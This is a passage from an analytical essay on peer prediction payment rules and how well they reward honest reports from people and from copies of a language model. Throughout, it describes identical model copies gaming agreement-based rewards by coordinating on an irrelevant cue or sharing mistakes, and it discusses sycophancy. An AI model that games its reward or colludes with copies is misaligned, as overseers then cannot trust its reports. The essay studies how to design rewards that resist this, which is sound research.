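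This is good evidence that the score can separate honest answers from instructed lies well enough to train on. However, three of the four copies were honest, and the program collected the pairs before the preference training began, so the copies that supplied the answers didn't change as the model learned. The experiment therefore couldn't show the runaway effect described above, or whether the score corrects mistakes that the honest copies share. The same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama model that Qiu and colleagues hadn't spoiled, as one would expect if the score only restores what the copies already know. Their slides list training all the models together, including the expert, as future work.

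Training a model to agree with itself can also make its agreement less informative. Before training, a model's samples usually agree more often on questions it gets right, so a payer can treat disagreement as a warning. *LLMs as a Jury* finds that agreement among samples of one model can be a better guide to whether the answer is right than agreement among different models, even though the group of different models is more accurate. Once the model has learned to give the same answer each time it is asked a question, its samples agree even on the questions it gets wrong.

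## What restores a reward for truth

A payer who has only the reports can't tell shared knowledge from a shared mistake, so every remedy needs something more. The payer can find out what the reporters are copying, check some answers against a trusted source, ask reporters what they expect the others to say, or pair them with peers who make different mistakes. Only some of these remedies work for identical copies.

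### Paying only for what the shared part leaves over

If the payer has his own sample of what the reporters may be copying, he can pay only for agreement beyond it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, worked this out for people who label data online and let a language model do the work. (They cite a study that put the share of workers using language models for one summarization task as high as 40%.) Their rule, the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, goes like this:

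1. The payer has a language model answer the tasks and sorts them into groups by its answer. With scans, one group holds those the model calls malignant and the other those it calls benign.
2. Within each group he computes Δ from the reports, as in ordinary correlated agreement, and counts a pair of reports as a match if its Δ is positive in that group.
3. He pays a reporter 1 if her report on a task matches a peer's report on the same task. He subtracts 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different task *from the same group*.
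4. He averages these payments within each group and weights each average by the group's share of the tasks.

The third step is the important change. Suppose the model is right on 80% of scans and its errors are unrelated to those of careful readers. Under ordinary correlated agreement, two workers who copy the model's answers earn 0.50 and two careful readers earn 0.18. Under the new rule, the copiers match on every pair of scans within a group, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. The careful readers still earn 0.115, which is less than before because the model's answers already contain part of the information in theirs. If the model were right on 95% of scans, they would earn 0.034.

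In the theory, each worker can observe a careful signal and a cheap one, and the two are related only through the truth. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions in order to rule out every kind of cheating:

- Once the payer's sample is known, a worker's cheap signal reveals almost nothing more about the truth (Assumption 4.1). The allowed deviation for worker i is εᵢ.
- Once the truth and the payer's sample are known, two workers' cheap signals reveal almost nothing more about each other (Assumption 4.2). The allowed deviation is ε.

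Theorem 4.3 then limits what workers i and j can gain over honest reporting by any strategies at all. With k possible answers, the limit is

(ε + εᵢ + εⱼ)k² + (εᵢ + εⱼ)k³,

provided that the payer knows which pairs count as matches and that honest workers earn more than this amount. The condition is demanding. If all three deviations are 0.01, the limit is 0.28 for yes/no tasks, more than twice what the careful readers earn. With five possible answers it is 3.25, far more than any payment can be.

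The payer can't simply drop the assumptions either. By Proposition 4.4, if the workers' cheap signals remain related by an amount d, there is a situation in which some joint strategy pays at least 8d² more than honesty, or 0.08 when d is 0.1. In the example used in the proof, a careful "no" and a cheap "yes" each perfectly predict the peer's signal of the same kind, but a careful "yes" and a cheap "no" don't. Workers who answer "no" only when both of their signals are "no" combine the reliable information from each.

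Few workers would do the careful work and then spoil it like this, so Zhang and colleagues also consider "naive" strategies, in which a worker reports her careful signal on some tasks and copies the model or guesses on the others. A much weaker condition is enough for these strategies (Assumption 4.5). Given the payer's sample, two careful signals must be more strongly related than two low-effort signals, or than a careful signal and a low-effort one.

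They tested these conditions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons in which people had rated two AI answers to the same prompt. Five language models labeled each item three times, and GPT-4 was the strongest of the five. The stronger assumptions generally failed. Even when the payer's sample and the cheater's answers came from the same model, conditioning weakened but didn't remove the relation between the cheater's labels and human ones. The weaker condition generally held, as long as the payer used the same model as the cheaters.

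Conditioning on one sample doesn't fully remove the reward for copying. This happens with the model that has a preferred answer for each scan, which is right 80% of the time and appears in 95% of its samples. One sample doesn't reveal the preferred answer for certain, so two other samples remain correlated. Conditioning lowers the copiers' earnings from 0.405 to 0.077. Careful readers with 80% accuracy earn more than that, 0.128, but readers with 70% accuracy earn only 0.057, so they would still earn more by copying. Conditioning on the most common answer among many samples would come closer to removing this correlation completely.

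Zhang and colleagues also tried to catch cheaters. They replaced some of the human labelers with three kinds of simulated cheater, each making up between 0 and 20% of all labelers. One kind copied GPT-4, another guessed, and the third almost always gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that a real labeler scores higher than a simulated cheater. The figure in brackets is the 10th percentile across trials.

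| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The improvement is large on the preference data and small on the rest, though the bad trials improve everywhere. In most cases the payer could beat ordinary correlated agreement with the model's answers to only half of the tasks. If the payer doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each candidate model and keeping the lowest score. But when there are few cheaters, or each uses a different model, older statistical methods catch them just as well. The method also assumes that careful people are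 the right standard.

Identical copies share everything in their answers, so conditioning on another copy's answers removes the shared truth along with the shared error. Every report within a group is then the same, and every copy earns zero, whether its answers are right or wrong. Copies that instead answer according to whether the file number is odd still earn 0.50, more than they would earn by answering truthfully, because the file number is unrelated to the groups and the rule counts agreement about it as new information.

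Conditioning does better when the payer knows what the misconception is. If the payer sorts the scans by their edges, the textbook readers, who call every growth with a ragged edge malignant, earn nothing, while two readers who read every scan correctly earn 0.286 from each other. A reader who corrects her mistake before anybody else no longer loses 0.12, and she gains as soon as any of her peers do the same. Identical copies that learned to read correctly would also earn more than before, although they would still earn more from the file numbers. However, the payer must have learned about ragged edges from somewhere other than the reports.

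### Checking some answers against a trusted source

A payer can usually get a few answers from someone he trusts. A teaching assistant can mark some of the essays, and a hospital can order biopsies for some of the growths. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using such trusted reports. Their theorems on low-effort signals showed that no payment rule based only on reports can guarantee that honesty pays best. In both methods, the payer checks each report with probability p and pays for agreement with the trusted report. For unchecked reports, one method uses a peer prediction payment, and the other pays a fixed amount whatever anybody reported.

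The payment for a checked report has the same form as correlated agreement, with the trusted report in place of the peer's. In the scan example, with biopsies as trusted reports, a careful reader earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on a checked scan. A reader who follows a hash of the patient's file earns 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Suppose that careful reading costs 0.05 a scan. With fixed pay for unchecked scans, reading is worthwhile if

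0.30p − 0.05 ≥ 0,

so checking 17% of the scans is enough. This holds whatever the other readers do, because their reports don't affect her pay.

Now suppose that the payer uses correlated agreement for the unchecked scans, where careful readers earn 0.18 from each other and readers who all follow the hash earn 0.50. For careful reading to pay everyone at least as much as following the hash, he needs

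0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.05 ≥ 0.50(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 60%. He could instead try to make the hash unstable, so that a reader surrounded by hash users would gain by reading carefully on her own. That takes 69%, because such a reader gives up all of her peer payments. Adding peer payments has more than tripled the number of biopsies the payer needs.

Gao and colleagues' Theorem 3 makes this general. Consider the best strategy that takes no effort, and suppose that when effort is free and the payer checks nothing, everyone following it is an equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Then, whatever effort really costs, the payer needs at least as many checks with peer payments as without them. He also gets a weaker guarantee, since honesty is only the best-paid equilibrium and not the best choice regardless of what others do. They show that the condition holds for every universal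 method they knew of, assuming that the cue splits tasks evenly among the possible answers. (For methods that also ask reporters to predict one another's answers, they add a technical condition on the scoring rule.)

The theorem requires protection against the worst case, in which everyone settles on the cue. If readers have no cue in common, correlated agreement alone makes careful reading worthwhile in the example, since 0.18 is more than 0.05, and the payer needs no biopsies. A payer can also check fewer scans and pay more for each one checked. If he pays ten times as much, he needs to check only 1.7% of scans, provided readers don't mind the risk.

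Paying identical copies based on trusted reports can make honesty their best-paid strategy, which no agreement payment could do. On each checked scan, copies that are right 80% of the time earn 0.30 if they report honestly, −0.30 if they flip their answers and nothing if they follow file numbers. Honest copies that are always right earn 0.50. The copies can't gain by switching strategies together, because none of them is paid for matching another. Adding peer payments would again reward following file numbers. If one scan in ten is malignant and the copies are always right, peer payments give them 0.18 for honesty and 0.50 for following file numbers. The payer would then have to check at least 64% of the scans even if reading them took the copies no effort, whereas without peer payments any amount of checking would make honesty pay better.

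With random checks, the average penalty for a type of mistake is proportional to how common it is. Copies that flip their answers only on the 2% of scans from the old machine lose an average of 0.012 per checked scan. This makes honesty strictly better in theory, but it is a very weak signal for training a model on such payments.

The trusted source must not share the reporters' mistake. If the expert who checks the scans studied the misleading textbook too, a reader who follows the book earns 0.42 on each checked scan, and one who reads correctly earns 0.30. Gao and colleagues exclude this by assuming that trusted reports are noisy but unbiased.

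Checks also reward each reporter's own accuracy, but the payer may need reports that are accurate when combined. In the essay class, a student who judged the writing was right about the content 74% of the time, against 70% for one who judged the content itself. Checks against the true quality of the content would pay the first student 0.24 and the second 0.20. This would push the whole class toward judging the writing, even though ten students who judge content are a better guide together. Gao and colleagues assume that a checked reporter always does better with the careful signal, but in this class a checked student does better by judging the writing.

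### Correcting for noise whose size is known

A trusted source doesn't have to be right every time. If the payer knows how often it is wrong in each direction, he can correct the payments for its errors. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how. Let S(report, truth) be the payment that the payer would make if he could see the truth. Let e₁ be the probability that his reference is "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ the probability that it is "yes" when the truth is "no". He pays

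- [(1 − e₀) S(report, yes) − e₁ S(report, no)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) when the reference is "yes", and
- [(1 − e₁) S(report, no) − e₀ S(report, yes)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) when the reference is "no".

On average, this payment equals what he would have paid if he had known the truth. Suppose that 30% of the growths are malignant, that the reference is a blood test with 80% accuracy in both directions, and that S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A report that matches the test earns 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and one that doesn't earns −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. A reader with 80% accuracy matches the test on 68% of scans and averages 0.80, while a perfect reader matches it on 80% and averages 1.00, so each reader's average payment equals her accuracy.

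This requires the blood test's errors to be unrelated to the readers' errors. If they are unrelated, the rule works for identical copies too. Honest copies with 80% accuracy earn 0.80 each, and copies that flip their answers earn 0.20. The payer loses some precision, because the variance of the payments grows with the inverse square of 1 − e₁ − e₀. If the test were right only 60% of the time, the payer would need nine or ten times as many scans to measure a reader's accuracy equally well.

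Liu and colleagues' full method uses a randomly chosen peer's report as the reference instead of the blood test, and estimates the peers' error rates from the reports themselves. The payer counts how often one peer answers "yes", how often two peers both do, and how often three do. If errors are independent, these three rates depend on only three unknowns, the share of malignant growths and the two error rates. With 30% malignant growths and 80% accuracy, the rates are 38%, 22% and 15.9%, and solving the equations recovers the 80%.

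There is always a second solution, in which all the answers are reversed. To rule it out, the payer must know whether more or fewer than half of the right answers are "yes", and the method doesn't work if exactly half are. The method also assumes that there are many tasks, that they look alike beforehand, that each reporter uses the same strategy for all of them, and that signals are conditionally independent. Liu and colleagues say they need the last assumption to exclude "side information" that reporters could use to coordinate. With such information, they write, no mechanism can elicit truthful predictions without access to the truth.

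To see what correlation does to the method, suppose again that all readers receive the same draw on a fraction r of the scans:

| r | One "yes" | Two "yes" | Three "yes" | Estimated accuracy of peers | Pay of a reader with 80% accuracy | Pay of a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 22% | 15.9% | 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 30% | 27.0% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

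The estimate counts every shared mistake as a sign of accuracy. When the readers share half their draws, the perfect reader already earns less than the others, and identical copies have an estimated error rate of zero. Knowing the peers' true error rates wouldn't fix this. With the correct 20% in the formula and r at 0.5, the reader with 80% accuracy earns 1.07, which implies accuracy above 100%, while the perfect reader earns 1.00.

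Liu and colleagues prove that comparing four or more reports adds no information under their assumptions, but a fourth report can reveal that those assumptions are false. At r = 0.5, the solution to the three equations implies that four readers will all say "yes" on 24.6% of scans, but they actually do so on 25.2%. The payer would need thousands of scans to detect this difference. Identical copies produce no difference, because their reports fit the assumption of perfect accuracy exactly.

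If the payer knows that fewer than half of the growths are malignant, the method stops copies from earning as much by flipping all their answers as by reporting the truth. When they flip, he sees "yes" on 62% of scans. The equations then give error rates of 100% in both directions and the formulas reverse the reference, so every flipped report earns 0 instead of 1. But copies that say "yes" to the wrong 38% of scans still earn as much as copies that say "yes" to the right ones.

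Liu and colleagues tested their scores on 14 datasets of human forecasts and found that they recovered forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did. Wang and colleagues later used the same datasets to look for good forecasters. For this purpose, they found no statistically significant difference between these scores and four others, including correlated agreement. So the correction seems to matter less when the payer only wants to find the better forecasters. An earlier paper, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), criticizes ordinary peer prediction scores for measuring how reports correlate rather than how good they are. The table shows that the corrected scores can have the same fault when errors are shared.

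### Asking reporters what the others will answer

Sometimes a few reporters know that the rest are wrong. They usually also know that they will be outvoted, but their answers don't show this. A payer can learn it by also asking each reporter to predict how everybody else will answer, then looking for the answer that is more common than predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half of the people choose when the average prediction was a quarter. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) states the rule for yes/no questions, which is to accept an answer if its actual share is larger than its average predicted share, even when only a minority gave it.

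*Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) illustrates the rule with a debate that prison inmates won against a Harvard team. Suppose each of three judges votes for the inmates 90% of the time when they are better, but votes for Harvard only 40% of the time when Harvard is better. The judges err independently, and either team is equally likely to be better. The majority then picks the better team 97% of the time when the inmates are better and 35% of the time when Harvard is, or 66% overall.

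A judge who votes for Harvard puts the probability that another judge votes for Harvard at 0.34, and a judge who votes for the inmates puts it at 0.22. If Harvard wins whenever its share of the votes is above the judges' average prediction, one vote out of three is enough, since 33% is more than the predicted 26%. With three judges, this rule picks the better team about 75% of the time. With a very large panel, it would always be right, because Harvard would get 40% of the votes against a prediction of 27% when it was better, and 10% against a prediction of 23% when it wasn't. A majority vote of that large panel would always go to the inmates.

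The Bayesian truth serum turns this idea into a payment. Each answer earns the logarithm of its actual share of responses divided by the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and a second score rewards each reporter for predicting accurately. Suppose people are asked which American state is closest to Africa. Nine in ten say Florida and expect 2% of the others to say Maine, while the experts say Maine and expect 10% to agree with them. Maine then earns ln(0.10/0.023) = 1.45, and Florida earns ln(0.90/0.97) = −0.08. This rule therefore pays the expert to contradict the popular mistake, which output agreement paid her to repeat.

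The method needs many reporters, because the actual shares of answers in a small group are a poor test of its predictions. It also requires reporters to care only about the payment. Riley points out that a judge who wants her favorite to win can predict that everyone else will vote for the other side, which lowers the share of votes her own side needs. If all the judges do this, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. He proves that a rule involving no chance can make almost no use of predictions if it must treat both answers equally, treat all judges equally and resist such tactics. His numerical search also found no randomized rule that beat the majority. Some rules do better if part of the panel is honest whatever the incentives. One of them makes 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than the majority when half of the judges are honest.

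The evidence from language models is mixed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) compared ways of combining four models' answers on one dataset. In all seven combinations of models reported, picking the surprisingly popular answer was less accurate than a majority vote, by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. The majority was right 83% to 90% of the time, so there were few mistakes to correct and many right answers to overturn. The paper's own weighting methods beat the majority by roughly one to three points.

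Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt whatever view the user seems to hold. They asked a model true/false questions in which the user pressed for one answer, and sampled a group of responses to each. Every response contained an answer and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how the rest of the group would answer. They computed the reward without using the correct answers. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

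Every sample sees the user's view, so a reward for plain agreement would favor samples that follow it together. Mytsyk and colleagues treat each sample as an independent draw from the model's own belief about the answer. They call a response honest if it is faithful to that belief, which they state need not be correct. They prove that in a large group a response that follows the user earns less on average than an honest one, however many of the others follow the user. So their reward can stop a model from giving answers that don't match its belief, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to correct a false belief. The rise in accuracy probably means that the model's beliefs were already correct for most of the questions.

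It is also unclear how much the predictions contributed. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the score for accurate predictions from the reward, sycophancy didn't fall. But another rule, which asks for no predictions and gives extra reward for rare answers, worked about as well as the full method. They conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is what matters, and call it only a conjecture because they compared just four rules on one dataset.

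Identical copies all give the same answer, so the Bayesian truth serum pays each of them zero, whatever that answer is. The rule doesn't reward copies for their shared mistakes, but it also gives them no reason to correct those mistakes.

A group of models from different developers may contain such a minority. Manrique and colleagues conclude from the failure of the majority vote on the Colombian legal questions that no unsupervised method of combining answers can recover the group's knowledge. But they didn't ask the models to predict one another's answers, so they didn't test a rule that uses predictions.

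### Pairing reporters with less related peers

The payer can also keep correlated agreement and change who is compared with whom. In the scan example, a reader gained by becoming perfectly accurate only if the correlation between her errors and her peer's was below 0.375. For yes/no tasks with balanced answers and errors, the limit for readers with accuracy p is 1 − 1/(2p):

| Accuracy of the readers | Error correlation below which a perfect reader earns more |
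|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.44 |

On difficult tasks, payment for agreement rewards reporters for becoming accurate only if their noise is almost uncorrelated. Even on easy tasks, the highest correlation that allows this is below one half. Most of the correlations that researchers have measured between language models are near or above these limits.

This remedy does help with identical copies. Suppose the company has ten copies of one model and ten of another, and pays each copy only for agreeing with copies of the other model. If the first model's copies all flip their answers, the copies they are compared with don't, so peer prediction penalizes them as it would a single copy that flipped alone. When the two models' errors are unrelated, the flip lowers their payment from 0.18 to −0.18. They also earn nothing by following a cue the second model doesn't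 use or by making mistakes that only the first model makes.

The protection covers only errors the two models don't share. If both learned from the same textbook, both are still rewarded for relying on ragged edges. The protection also disappears if a developer trains both models together on this reward, because they can then settle on a common cue, as copies of a single model would.

The peer must also know something about the task. Nobody earns anything from a peer who answers by tossing a coin, and a careful reader earns a third less from an independent peer with 70% accuracy than from one with 80%. The payer can make up for the weaker peer by raising the value of a unit by half, but this makes the payments noisier.

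A payer who combines the answers faces a similar choice between accuracy and variety. In the model used by *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a large group's majority is wrong with probability

1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √ρ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the voters' hidden scores. Voters with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7 reach an error rate of 16%. Voters with 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 do better, at 11%. At 70% accuracy the less related group is wrong 17% of the time, and its advantage is gone. So giving up five points of accuracy for variety is worthwhile here and giving up ten is not.

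People may make different mistakes than language models do. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, people's labels were related to one another in ways that none of the five language models reproduced. But the tasks were subjective, and the models are now old. Even then, before conditioning, GPT-4's ratings of AI answers were more closely related to an expert's than two experts' ratings were to each other.

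To choose less related peers, the payer needs some tasks with known answers. Different names and developers are weak evidence that reporters are unrelated, and he can't tell from the reports alone whether reporters agree because they are accurate or because they err together. With about 400 such tasks, he could estimate the error correlation of a pair to within roughly 0.05 (one standard error). He could then use the pairing for many tasks whose answers he doesn't know, as long as the reporters keep making mistakes in the same way and nobody trains them on the payments.
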